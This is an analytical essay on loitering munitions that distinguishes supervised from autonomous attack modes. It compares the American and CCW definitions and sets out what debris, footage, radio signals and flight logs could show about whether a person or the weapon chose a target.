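# Supervised and autonomous modes in loitering munitions: telling which was used, and what disclosure would prove it

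## How a loitering munition attacks and where people take part

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It can wait over an area, find a target and destroy itself by striking it. News reports often call it a kamikaze or suicide drone. The smallest models fit in a soldier's backpack and stay up for about 15 minutes, while larger ones fly for several hours.

Loitering munitions are unusual because they wait before attacking. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, point out that the people who launch such a weapon need not know exactly when or where it will strike. A person or software has to settle those details later. The weapon's operating mode is the setting that determines which steps a person carries out and which the weapon does. In a supervised mode, a person must approve the attack on a particular object or can stop it in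 time. In an autonomous mode, the weapon chooses the object and strikes it with no person approving the choice or able to stop it. States and researchers disagree about exactly where to draw the line between the two modes. Some loitering munitions can attack in either mode, and a bystander watching the final dive might see no difference.

### Missiles, piloted drones and drones sent to coordinates

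A guided missile also steers itself onto a target, but it has little time to look for one. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, has about four and a half minutes and 55 miles between launch and detonation, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, a commentary by the journalist Kelsey Atherton. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition for the same kind of target, can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles, though its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises nine hours. Operators of many loitering munitions can also call off a strike late in the flight, which few missiles allow.

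A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies by hand using video from its nose camera. When armed with an explosive charge, it flies into its target, as a loitering munition does. In its basic form it has no search function, so the pilot has to look for the target, choose it and steer the drone into it.

Other drones fly to a preset location and do not search for a target when they arrive. Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* describes the Iranian Shahed family, which Russia has used in Ukraine, as relying on satellite navigation and inertial sensors to reach a target fixed before launch. The term "one-way attack drone" covers both these drones and loitering munitions, though much press coverage treats it as equivalent to "loitering munition".

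Loitering munitions have never been clearly separate from missiles and other drones. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions In Focus* (2017) traced the confusion back to the Kettering Bug, a First World War aircraft that delivered its charge by crashing. The United States officially classes its Switchblade loitering munition as a missile. Wartime production has blurred the categories further. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found Russian builders turning one airframe into a loitering munition, a reconnaissance aircraft or a cargo carrier with small changes to the body and software. On the Ukrainian side, The Fourth Law makes a camera and computer module, priced at $50 to $100, that automatically steers an ordinary FPV drone onto a target. The price comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities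 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS that drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers. An investigator can therefore learn little from the type of aircraft alone about who chose a target.

### One attack from launch to impact

IAI's Harpy has a seeker that detects radar signals, and it can complete an attack with nobody involved after launch. The Harop, a later, related weapon, has daylight and infrared cameras and a data link that carries video to the operator and commands back to the weapon. IAI advertises the Harop as a weapon whose operator selects the target.

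Before launch, a person chooses the area and time in which an attack may happen. The crew loads a route or a set of coordinates. For a Harpy, the crew also specifies which radar frequencies to attack. A camera-guided weapon that will search by itself needs software trained on target classes, which are categories of object such as trucks or fuel tanks. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it planned sentry drones that would remove people from even this step by taking off on their own as an enemy drone approached, but these were not yet a product at the time.

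The operator can redirect the weapon in transit but rarely needs to fly it by hand. An executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. To fly there on its own, the weapon needs an autopilot and a way to determine its position. Satellite navigation can provide the position unless it is jammed. When it is jammed, some Ukrainian long-range drones compare their camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. Weapons can fly automatically in this way in both supervised and autonomous modes.

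The weapon circles over the area and searches it. The operator of a Polish Warmate, for instance, can have it circle by itself or put it into a slow dive to examine a possible target. To search without a person, the weapon needs a suitable sensor. It also needs firm limits on area and time if the crew wants any control over the outcome.

Detection means noticing a possible object of interest, and classification means deciding what it probably is. A person does both by watching video. The video may be grainy, and the person may be tired or under fire. Automatic target recognition software does both by matching sensor data against stored patterns. For a radar, the pattern can be as simple as a frequency band. For a camera, it is usually a trained model on a small computer. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, that recognises tanks and artillery but also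 infantry, minivans and civilian cars, and locks on from a kilometre away. Even a correct label of "minivan" doesn't establish who is inside or whether the law permits an attack on it. Decoys, bad weather and cluttered backgrounds also make the labels less reliable.

Target selection means choosing the particular object to strike, rather than an area or a kind of target. A Harop operator selects the target from the video. A Harpy crew decides to destroy any enemy radar within a certain area and period, and the weapon selects which radar to strike. Automating this choice requires little extra hardware, but the weapon needs a rule for turning a match into a choice, such as which of two trucks to strike and the minimum confidence score required.

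Approval is the only step in the sequence that a machine cannot perform. A person looks at the selected object and authorises the strike, which requires a working data link at that moment. A weapon acting alone goes straight from selection to attack.

Terminal guidance, the automatic steering onto an object in the last part of the flight, often begins after a person has chosen the target. With VGI-9, a guidance system for Ukrainian FPV drones, someone enters a PIN code before the mission to enable the targeting function. The pilot then flies to the area, finds a target on the screen, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The onboard computer then flies the drone to the target, even if it is a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. The pilot can still adjust the aim while the radio link lasts, for example towards a tank's thinner armour, but the drone continues if the link fails. A drone can therefore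 fly its last kilometre without radio contact towards an object that a person picked, which makes it harder to infer the mode from how an attack ended.

The attack ends in impact or an abort. A Harop operator can break off the dive and try again with the same aircraft. A Harpy can abort without an operator and return to circling if the radar goes silent. When a weapon that depends on a link loses its connection, what it does next depends largely on its link-loss behaviour, meaning whether the maker or crew has set it to return, abort, continue to a chosen target or search for one.

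### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually compress all this into three phrases about a "loop" of decision. Bode and Watts use a scheme with five levels, which they base on work by Noel Sharkey:

| What the person does | Phrase | Human act |
|---|---|---|
| Considers a specific target, often by looking at it, and starts the attack | In the loop | Selection |
| Picks from a list of targets that the system has generated | In the loop | Selection |
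| Approves an attack on a target that the system has identified | On the loop | Approval |
| Has a limited time to stop an attack that the system will otherwise make | On the loop | Veto |
| Takes no direct part; the system selects by pre-programmed target profile and attacks | Out of the loop | None |

The phrases are used inconsistently, even by specialists. In this scheme, a person who approves a target that the system has found is *on* the loop, yet the same study's summary lists authorising strikes on "system-designated targets" among the features that makers advertise as "human-in-the-loop". A manufacturer's brochure deserves at least as much suspicion. It is safer to state whether a person must approve the attack or can only veto it. A weapon that needs approval attacks only if a person agrees, whereas one subject to a veto attacks unless a person objects in time, so a distracted operator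 or a broken link prevents the attack in the first case and allows it in the second.

### Why makers build in more than one mode

Jamming is the most pressing reason. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within 200 to 300 metres, where a piloted drone makes its final approach, and larger transmitters cover far wider areas. Even without jamming, hills, buildings and the horizon block radio signals as distance grows. Delay is another reason, as CSIS's interviewees reported lags of two to three seconds, long enough to miss a fast vehicle.

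According to the same interviews, missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, or 30 to 50 percent with skilled pilots. Automatic navigation raises the rate to around 70 to 80 percent. These are estimates, some of them probably from people who sell the equipment, and they count a hit within a reasonable radius of the aim point as a success. They also don't support the argument that weapons must choose their own targets, because most of the gain that CSIS describes comes from automating the last stretch of the flight after a pilot has confirmed the target.

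There are two main arguments for more autonomy. The link may fail before anyone has found a target, and one operator may have to control many munitions at once. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, claims that one operator can effectively control up to ten of them in a coordinated attack. One person cannot study ten video feeds with equal care, so a force that wants large salvoes must either accept hastier approvals or skip some. Atherton writes that requiring human approval weakens the weapon in the jammed environments where it would be most useful.

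A supervised mode is still useful because people judge context better than recognition software, an approving operator can wait for a passer-by to leave, and the law of armed conflict requires judgements that cannot be reduced to recognising a target class. A weapon with both modes lets its user have an operator approve attacks where the link holds and attack autonomously where it does not. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which mode was used, since the presence of an autonomous function does not show that anyone used it.

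### From radar seekers to cameras

Early loitering munitions needed no supervision in the air because they attacked radars, whose transmissions revealed their positions. Surface-to-air missiles had brought down more than 200 American aircraft over Vietnam, and by the mid-1970s the Pentagon had a plan for "harassment drones" that would circle over an area until a radar switched on, then dive into it. If the radar switched off again, the drone would keep circling, which discouraged the crew from turning it back on. American work with West Germany on one such system, Locust, lost momentum. West Germany then turned to Israel, and by the mid-1980s two very similar aircraft had emerged, the German DAR and the Israeli Harpy. *Unmanned and Intelligent*, an article in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, dates the Harpy's deployment to the late 1980s.

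Cameras let loitering munitions attack more kinds of targets and brought people back into the attack, because someone had to interpret the images. IAI developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s and showed the camera-guided Harop in 2009. The Switchblade gave infantry a weapon with a range of about 10 kilometres and a live video feed. The number of one-way attack drone types then grew from roughly 35 in 2017 to more than 200 in a 2023 survey.

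Recognition software now allows a camera-guided weapon to attack without an operator. An earlier CSIS study concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present" on the Ukrainian battlefield, but by April 2026 Bondar judged that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found that it had a capable onboard computer and no communication parts for an operator to use.

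### Telling the modes apart after a strike

In every mode, international humanitarian law requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The mode does affect whose conduct an inquiry should examine. If an operator approved the specific target, investigators can ask what was on the screen, how long the operator had and what he or she knew. If the weapon selected the target, there was no such approval to examine, and the inquiry turns to the commander who chose the area, the hours and the target class, and to those who tested the software and cleared it for use. A force that can leave the mode unclear can also leave unclear which of these people is accountable. States have not yet agreed on dedicated rules. Anews reported that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 extended expert talks on autonomous weapons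 for two more years without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

Bode and Watts surveyed two dozen models and concluded that nobody could verify from public material whether and when forces used even the Harpy and the Harop in autonomous or manual modes. Atherton had the same difficulty with a reported drone attack in Libya in 2020. Physical evidence can mislead too. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) linked the attack to autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* noted that missing control antennas would not by themselves prove that the weapon chose its target, since it might have been flying a preset route. The attacking force may have records of the settings and the operator's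 commands. What could anyone else find in the debris, the footage or the paperwork to show whether a person or a program chose the target?

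## What counts as supervised and what counts as autonomous

The question of whether a person or a program chose a target has at least three meanings, so people could give different answers and all be telling the truth. Suppose a loitering munition destroys a fuel truck and a reporter asks the army whether the attack was autonomous. An engineer calls the weapon autonomous because its software can find and strike trucks without help. The crew's commander calls the attack supervised because he set the weapon to wait for an operator's approval. The operator admits that she had six screens to watch and approved the strike without looking.

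### Capability, mode and conduct

The engineer described the weapon's capability, which is what its hardware and software allow it to do. The commander described the mode, which is how he set the weapon for that flight. The operator described her conduct, which is what she did. People often confuse the three and mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

A loitering munition's capabilities do not prove which mode was used in a particular strike. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, groups the Harpy and the Harop with the Phalanx, a naval gun that searches, tracks and fires without operator input. But IAI advertises the Harop as a weapon whose operator selects the target. Both descriptions may be accurate, and finding a Harop at the site of a strike would not show whether its operator had selected the target.

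A weapon's mode does not prove how its crew used it. A crew can set a weapon to require approval and then approve everything it finds. The mode may also change between launch and impact. For example, a crew can launch a weapon to search by itself, watch its video, and take manual control when something appears, so that a person chooses the target.

The operator's conduct does not prove which mode was used either. A recording of an operator who studies the screen and says "go" does not show that the weapon needed his approval to attack, because it might have attacked anyway unless he objected.

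A missing capability is more informative than a present one, because an operator cannot have controlled a munition in flight if it had no receiver. But the munition may still have been flying to coordinates that a person chose before launch, so missing antennas could not establish which mode was used in the Zaporizhzhia strike.

### Five settings

Makers and armies use many names for their settings, but most come down to five arrangements.

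| Setting | Who picks the object | Last moment a person can stop the strike | Is a data link needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted to impact | The pilot | Just before impact | Yes, throughout |
| Person selects, weapon steers | The operator | Lock-on; later if the link holds and the weapon accepts an abort | Until lock-on |
| Weapon proposes, person approves | The weapon suggests an object and the operator accepts or refuses it | Approval; later if the link holds and the weapon accepts an abort | Yes, for the approval |
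| Weapon attacks unless a person vetoes | The weapon | The end of the veto period | For the veto, but not for the attack |
| Weapon searches an area for a target class | The weapon, within the class, area and hours that the crew set | Launch, or the last contact if the weapon accepts a recall | No |

The last chance to stop a strike comes a little earlier than the table suggests, because video takes time to reach the operator. Ukrainian interviewees mentioned a delay of two to three seconds, during which a drone diving at 100 km/h covers roughly 55 to 85 metres. A delay that long would use up about half of a five-second veto window before the operator had seen anything.

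A weapon that searches by itself does not need a data link, but it may well have one so that its crew can watch the video, confirm the result or recall the weapon. A working radio is therefore compatible with every row of the table. Approval in flight requires a link, so proof that no link existed after launch would rule out such approval.

### The American definition

The United States has officially defined autonomous weapon systems since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department revised in January 2023. Under the revised text, which Sari quotes, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2012 definition of an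 autonomous system, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, had "human operator" instead of "operator". The department dropped "human" in 2023 but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no difference.

The 2023 wording may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement seems to have been published. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The change became known only when Bloomberg journalists saw the document.

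The American definition of an autonomous system depends on what the system can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous system depends on what someone intends it to do. A munition with a latent capability, meaning an autonomous function that its maker says is switched off, could meet both definitions. It can select targets if somebody changes a setting, but its owner intends it to strike only targets that an operator has selected.

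### The definition adopted in Geneva

A group of government experts adopted a newer definition on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its report. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The definition is a working characterisation and is not binding. Sari's EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes its opening sentence, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target, and to cause death by doing so, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

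Before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that whether a system counts depends on what it is capable of doing. The group had considered wording based on the purpose of the design or the system's primary function, but had not adopted it. He said a system still counts if people set a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. It does not count if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The transcript is automatic and has no official status, and a chair's understanding is only a guide to a text. Still, he gave it in a formal session hours before the group was due to adopt the text by consensus, and the one delegation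 that then took the floor did not dispute it.

If "operating together" is read broadly, a munition's debris may not show whether the system was autonomous. The expert group's earlier drafts, such as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari argues that the new phrase can cover a much looser network, in which one machine senses, another decides and a third strikes. A reconnaissance drone might find a vehicle, a computer on the ground might choose it, and a simple munition might fly to the coordinates. No person would have selected the target, but the munition's wreckage would contain no recognition software.

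### Where the veto falls

The next table applies both definitions to the five settings, assuming in each case that the weapon has only that setting. The classifications follow from the wording above, and neither the Pentagon nor the expert group has published such a table.

| Setting | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | CCW characterisation (2026) | Everyday description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted to impact | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Remote-controlled |
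| Person selects, weapon steers | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Human in the loop |
| Weapon proposes, person approves | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Human in the loop |
| Weapon attacks unless a person vetoes | Autonomous | Inside | Supervised, or human on the loop |
| Weapon searches an area for a target class | Autonomous | Inside | Fully autonomous |

A weapon that attacks unless its operator stops it is supervised in the everyday sense, but officially it is autonomous. It meets both definitions because it can select and engage a target without anyone's intervention. The Pentagon calls such weapons "operator-supervised". According to a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, people routinely confuse that term with "semi-autonomous". The confusion is understandable, since both terms sound like a halfway point, but only operator-supervised weapons officially count as autonomous.

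Pentagon documents don't use consistent terms either. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 contrasts today's practice, in which "a human initiates actions", with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It then raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems" as if these were a further step. But under the directive, a weapon that starts an attack while a person monitors it is already autonomous.

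"Semi-autonomous" can mislead in the other direction. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of the directive's semi-autonomous weapons. The same official category can therefore include a drone that a pilot flies by hand all the way to the target and one that finds the target and waits for permission.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts software that only draws an operator's attention to objects as assistance, provided the software has no capacity to respond to them by itself. A munition that is physically unable to attack without approval meets that condition. If the crew could switch off the approval requirement in a menu, the munition has that capacity even while the requirement is on. On the chair's reading of the CCW text, this second munition is a lethal autonomous weapon system even if an operator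 approves every strike. Both official definitions classify weapons, and neither can establish how a particular attack took place.

### When the link fails after approval

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a truck, a jammer then cuts the link, and the munition continues to the same truck and hits it. The attack fits the directive's semi-autonomous category because a person selected the target. It is also supervised in the sense that a person approved it, although nobody could have called it off once the link was cut.

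Several states were uneasy about how much this reasoning leaves out. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on the draft of 31 August, records Germany referring to concerns that excluding fire-and-forget weapons would make the characterisation too narrow. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the system operates in space and time. This is a good point, because we can predict a lot about what the munition will hit from the operator's approval if the truck is ten seconds away, but if it is twenty minutes away, the driver may have parked outside a clinic by the time the munition arrives.

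The classification can change if the munition loses the truck and attacks something else. Suppose the truck passes under a bridge and the tracker locks on to the next vehicle to emerge, which nobody approved. If the software was programmed to follow the original truck, this is a terminal guidance error. If it was programmed to search for any truck, the weapon selected a new target and was operating autonomously from that moment. A crew that sets the link-loss behaviour to "search" accepts this possibility before launch.

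If the link fails during a veto period and the munition attacks anyway, the supervised mode has become an autonomous one without anyone changing a setting.

### A weapon that homes in on radars

Some people treat the Harpy as an ordinary missile because it is simple by current standards. The question is whether its crew has already selected the target by setting the frequencies, area and period.

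Sari shows that "selection" can have two meanings. If it includes choosing a category of target, people do part of the selecting and no existing weapon does all of it. If it means only finding a particular member of that category, the weapon does all of it, but the description leaves out what people contributed. He prefers to base the definition on how the operator and the system divide the work. For CCW purposes, the chair's explanation largely settles the question, because a system that determines which objects within a class to attack, as the Harpy does, still falls within the characterisation.

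Designing a weapon to destroy equipment, such as a radar, does not exclude it from the CCW characterisation if its attack can kill. The CCW text concerns loss of life, and radars often have crews. The chair also stated that the words "is capable of" govern the manner of engagement as well.

Another objection is that matching a frequency hardly amounts to "identifying" anything. Ray Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers opposed restoring the word "identify" to the draft in January because it might narrow the scope. The word does not seem to exclude the Harpy, however. Sari describes a widespread assumption that autonomous weapons select targets by matching sensor data against a human-defined profile, and a frequency band is such a profile. A definition that excluded weapons with crude recognition would exempt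 the least discriminating ones.

Whether a person or the weapon selected the target can still depend on what the crew knew. If the crew has located a radar and sends a Harpy to destroy it, a person has selected the target, but if the crew only suspects that there are radars somewhere in the area, the weapon selects it. Both flights could use the same aircraft and leave the same crater. The CCW text would cover the weapon either way, because its capability is the same.

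### One named site with several possible targets

A commander might send a munition to a specific fuel depot without specifying which vehicle to attack there, leaving the munition to choose.

Delegates in Geneva argued over this through the word order of a proposed exception. The chair proposed exempting a "specific group of targets", while Bangladesh, Colombia and others wanted "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate explained that the chair's version could let a system identify individual targets within a broader category, whereas the alternative would make clear that a human had determined each one. That morning, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair had said he deliberately avoided the alternative because it would treat the components of the group as individual targets. In his explanation on 4 September, he then narrowed the exception to groups that people have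 determined themselves.

The answer depends on what the commander knew. If he had a photograph of six military trucks and ordered an attack on those trucks, he determined a specific group. The exception seems to apply, and the American phrase "specific target groups" supports this reading. If he knew only that the enemy stored fuel at the depot and told the munition to hit any truck it found, he chose a target class within a small area, and the exception does not apply. The difference matters if a civilian delivery truck arrives after the photograph was taken, because it is not one of the six, but software that recognises trucks may not be able to distinguish it from them.

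Even the attack on the six trucks is autonomous at the level of the particular object, because the munition selected which truck to destroy and no person approved that choice. Under either official definition, however, a government could correctly deny that it had used an autonomous weapon system in such an attack, provided that the munition could do nothing more autonomous than this. An investigator could not settle the mode from the order to attack the depot alone and would also have to consider the photograph.

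### Approval in a second or two

The quoted definitions set no minimum time for a decision. Under them, an operator has intervened whether they press a button after glancing at a box on a screen for one second or after studying the object for ten minutes. If one person controls ten munitions that all find something within the same minute, that person has an average of six seconds for each.

Critics of such arrangements argue that an approval of this kind is only nominal and that the attack is really autonomous. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

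1. Approval counts as supervision only if a person decides to attack this particular object.
2. To decide that, the person needs information about the object, time to consider it and a real possibility of refusing.
3. Some operators lack at least one of these, for example because the image is blurred or the next request is already waiting.
4. Such an operator approves whatever the software proposes, so the approval makes no difference to what the weapon strikes.
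5. The software has therefore chosen the object, and the attack is autonomous in all but name.

The law of armed conflict gives the second premise some support. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status and identifying the actual person or object targeted. He argues that the duty attaches to the actual object and continues until someone or something has identified it. An operator can hardly do all of this in one second. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the experts' final report affirms that human control and judgement are needed to comply with international law, and an operator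 who reacts by reflex exercises little judgement.

The third premise is less secure because timing the approval measures only the final act. An operator may have followed a truck for twenty minutes before the software drew a box around it, in which case a one-second approval would complete a long assessment. Sari describes military target selection as a process in which people and systems narrow down a pool of candidates over several stages. Türkiye's delegate made a related point before the adoption in Geneva, stating that references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Earlier work by colleagues can supply some of what a hurried operator lacks, but it helps less when the munition finds an object that nobody had seen before.

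The fourth premise is a factual claim that will be true of only some units. A trained person can recognise a bus in well under a second, so haste makes rubber-stamping more likely but not certain.

Even if all four premises hold in some case, the best reply is that the conclusion still confuses how the operator behaved with which mode was used. The munition could not attack until somebody pressed the button. If the operator had fainted or the link had failed, it would not have struck, whereas a munition that attacks unless vetoed, or one on an autonomous search, would have carried on. An operator who approves a strike without looking has still supervised it, but badly, just as someone who signs a contract without reading it has still signed it, but carelessly. The commander who gave her too many screens may also have supervised badly.

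A nominal approval can be classified as "supervised" because the weapon needed the button press, but accountability gives no special reason to do so. Defenders of this reply sometimes add that calling the attack autonomous would let those people escape blame. However, the British delegate in Geneva insisted that legal agency and judgement belong to the human and never to the system. On that view, people remain responsible in every mode, including when a Harpy searches alone.

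The reply is right about classification, but it makes the classification less reassuring. If so little scrutiny can count as approval, the statement that "an operator approved the strike" establishes the mode but reveals very little about whether a person weighed the target. A unit's record of refusals would give some indication. Operators who rejected none of several hundred proposals may have been rubber-stamping them, or they may have had accurate software. A commander could distinguish between these explanations by inserting false targets during training and counting how many the operators approve.

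## What an attack leaves behind that could show the mode

After a strike, people outside the attacking force usually have some debris, a few phone videos and witness accounts. Air defence units may also have recorded radio signals. A finding helps establish the mode only if it is more or less likely after an autonomous attack than after a supervised one. Many finds do not meet this condition, including an AI computer in the wreckage, which often makes headlines.

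### Witnesses and footage from the ground

Witnesses to a strike can report when the munition arrived, from which direction, how long it circled and what it hit. Security camera footage can be used to time the dive to the second. Residents, journalists and soldiers hold these accounts and recordings and often post them online.

Circling is some evidence against a flight to preset coordinates, because a munition that already has its aim point has little reason to circle. But it is no evidence of whether an operator or the munition itself was searching for the target, since a Harop circles while its operator studies the video and a Harpy circles until a radar switches on. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the problem this way: "An autonomous drone looks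 just like a non-autonomous one."

The last seconds of an attack are just as ambiguous. A munition may break off its dive because an operator noticed a child or because its software lost its lock on the target. Odd mistakes are more useful as evidence. If munitions of one type keep diving into cars that anyone would recognise as scrap, software may be choosing the targets. But the same thing could happen if an operator picked a tank and terminal guidance shifted to the wreck beside it.

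### The weapon's own video

Video from the munition's camera can show what an operator could have seen, and any on-screen markings can show when the software locked on. The attacking force nearly always holds the full recording and chooses which clips to publish. An outsider might get a copy by intercepting the signal or recovering a memory card.

A box drawn around a truck doesn't show who chose the truck, because the software may have drawn it as a suggestion, in response to the operator's click, or just before attacking on its own. Live video doesn't prove supervision either, since a crew can watch an autonomous attack it can't stop.

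A camera in the wreckage proves even less, because it may have recorded pictures without sending them to an operator. Kumar and Kothari examined a quadcopter that they had flown over their own test site in a simulated spying mission (*Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV*, 2023). It had a control receiver, a two-way telemetry radio and a high-definition camera, but they found no video transmitter. The camera ran on its own battery and saved its pictures to a card. An operator could have recalled the aircraft but could not have seen what was in front of it. If a munition had the same equipment, nobody could have approved a target from its pictures, even though it had two working radios.

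### Radio signals and apparent silence

A recording of the munition's video signal shows that a data link existed at that moment, so someone could have been watching. Air defence and electronic warfare units hold most of these recordings and have good reason not to publish them, because publishing them would show an enemy what the units can detect.

Radio silence is harder to interpret. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives it as one reason why Ukrainian experts believed the drones at Zaporizhzhia were autonomous. Silence from launch to impact would rule out radio control, but people on the ground rarely monitor a whole flight, and radio silence has several other explanations.

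| Explanation | Could a person have approved the target? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic link | Yes, until impact | A cable spool in the wreckage, or strands of fibre along the route |
| Operator locked on, then the link ended | Yes, before the lock | Signals recorded earlier in the flight |
| Antenna or radio damaged in flight | Yes, before the damage | Signals that stop suddenly, or damage that the final explosion can't explain |
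| Receivers missed the signal | Yes | Gaps in frequency coverage, or hills in the way |
| Link through the mobile phone network | Yes | A modem or SIM card, or the phone company's records |
| Flight to preset coordinates | Only before launch | Coordinates in the memory and no recognition software |
| Autonomous search | No | Software that goes from recognition to attack without a command |

The fibre-optic explanation matters most because it reverses the conclusion. A drone that sends its video down a thin fibre unwinding behind it can have no radio link and still have a pilot steering it until impact. The New York Times report itself, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), mentions that pilots control some drones through fibre-optic cables.

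The receivers may also simply have missed a signal. Mantas and Patsakis (2021) explain in *Who Watches the New Watchmen?*, a review of methods for investigating drones, that control, video and telemetry generally use different frequencies, so someone who monitors only the control band could miss a video signal. The operator's commands also come from a transmitter that may be many kilometres away, and the munition can receive them without sending anything back. A report that no signal was detected is therefore stronger evidence if the same receivers have picked up radio-controlled drones of the same model at the same distance on other days.

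### Antennas and computers in the wreckage

The side that controls the ground where a munition falls usually holds the debris. This is often the side that was attacked, which may want to portray the weapon as especially sinister.

An explosion can burn an antenna, throw it onto a roof or break it into unrecognisable pieces, so munitions that fail to explode are far more useful as evidence. If several intact examples have no antenna, and no connector, cable or empty mounting for one, the builders evidently left it out. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that some of the drones used against Zaporizhzhia had survived largely intact, and they showed reporters two of them. Meduza points out that the published material does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The intact drones are evidence about that one only if it had the same equipment, which is likely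 for a mass-produced model but not certain during a series of tests.

A surviving antenna may not have carried the operator's link, since satellite navigation also needs one, though only to receive signals. An examiner has to trace what each antenna connects to and which frequencies it suits.

Computers are easier to identify but prove less. The Jetson Orin is a small Nvidia computer that starts at $249 and can run recognition software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons, one of them a cruise missile. The computer can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, steer onto an object that a person has picked, or search for an object itself. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites an analyst who calls the module in an upgraded Shahed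 in effect a self-guiding warhead, which describes terminal guidance. Kramer quotes the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar calling the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It may well be good evidence of that, but it can't show on its own that a particular weapon could choose a target.

### Stored software, maps and settings

The memory of a recovered munition could show which mode was used, if it survives and the examiner can read it. It may contain terrain images, a route, target classes, link-loss settings and a flight log. Whoever recovers the memory has a copy of the software, but the maker and the attacking force have the original and any encryption keys.

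A list of target classes shows what the software can label, not what it would attack. An off-the-shelf model may include classes such as dogs and bicycles that nobody intended to hit, and a program may label trucks only to draw an operator's attention to them. To show that the weapon could choose targets, an examiner needs the rule that turns a label into an attack, such as an instruction to dive at any fuel tank with a confidence score above 80 percent. If the program waits for a command before diving, it only proposes targets for a person to approve. Even a rule that needs no command may be left over from an earlier test.

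An examiner can learn a great deal from an intact, unencrypted aircraft. Kumar and Kothari connected their quadcopter's autopilot to a computer by USB and read its settings. The quadcopter was set to return home if it lost the control radio for more than two seconds, but to do nothing if it lost the telemetry link. They also recovered the planned route, including the points where the aircraft was to hover for five seconds to take pictures. A separate memory card held the flight log, which covered 2 minutes 26 seconds and 295 metres and ended near the tenth waypoint, where they had staged the capture. This let them compare the plan with what happened. They did not have to deal with an explosion or encryption, which they list among the main obstacles.

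They also tested a method for cases with no log. They calculated a flight time of about 220 seconds from the charge left in the battery. This was roughly 50% too long because the calculation assumed ideal conditions. An investigator could use a similar estimate to judge whether a munition had flown straight to its target or spent time searching, but with an error that large, only a long search would be detectable.

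Flight-mode logs are more direct evidence of who was in control. ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages* documents the log format of an open-source autopilot for civilian drones. The log records each change of flight mode and the reason for it, such as a command from the ground station, a lost radio signal or the end of a mission. It also records the source of each command and the time since the last contact with the ground station. If a munition kept such a log, an examiner might establish that it lost contact a minute before impact and changed mode as a result.

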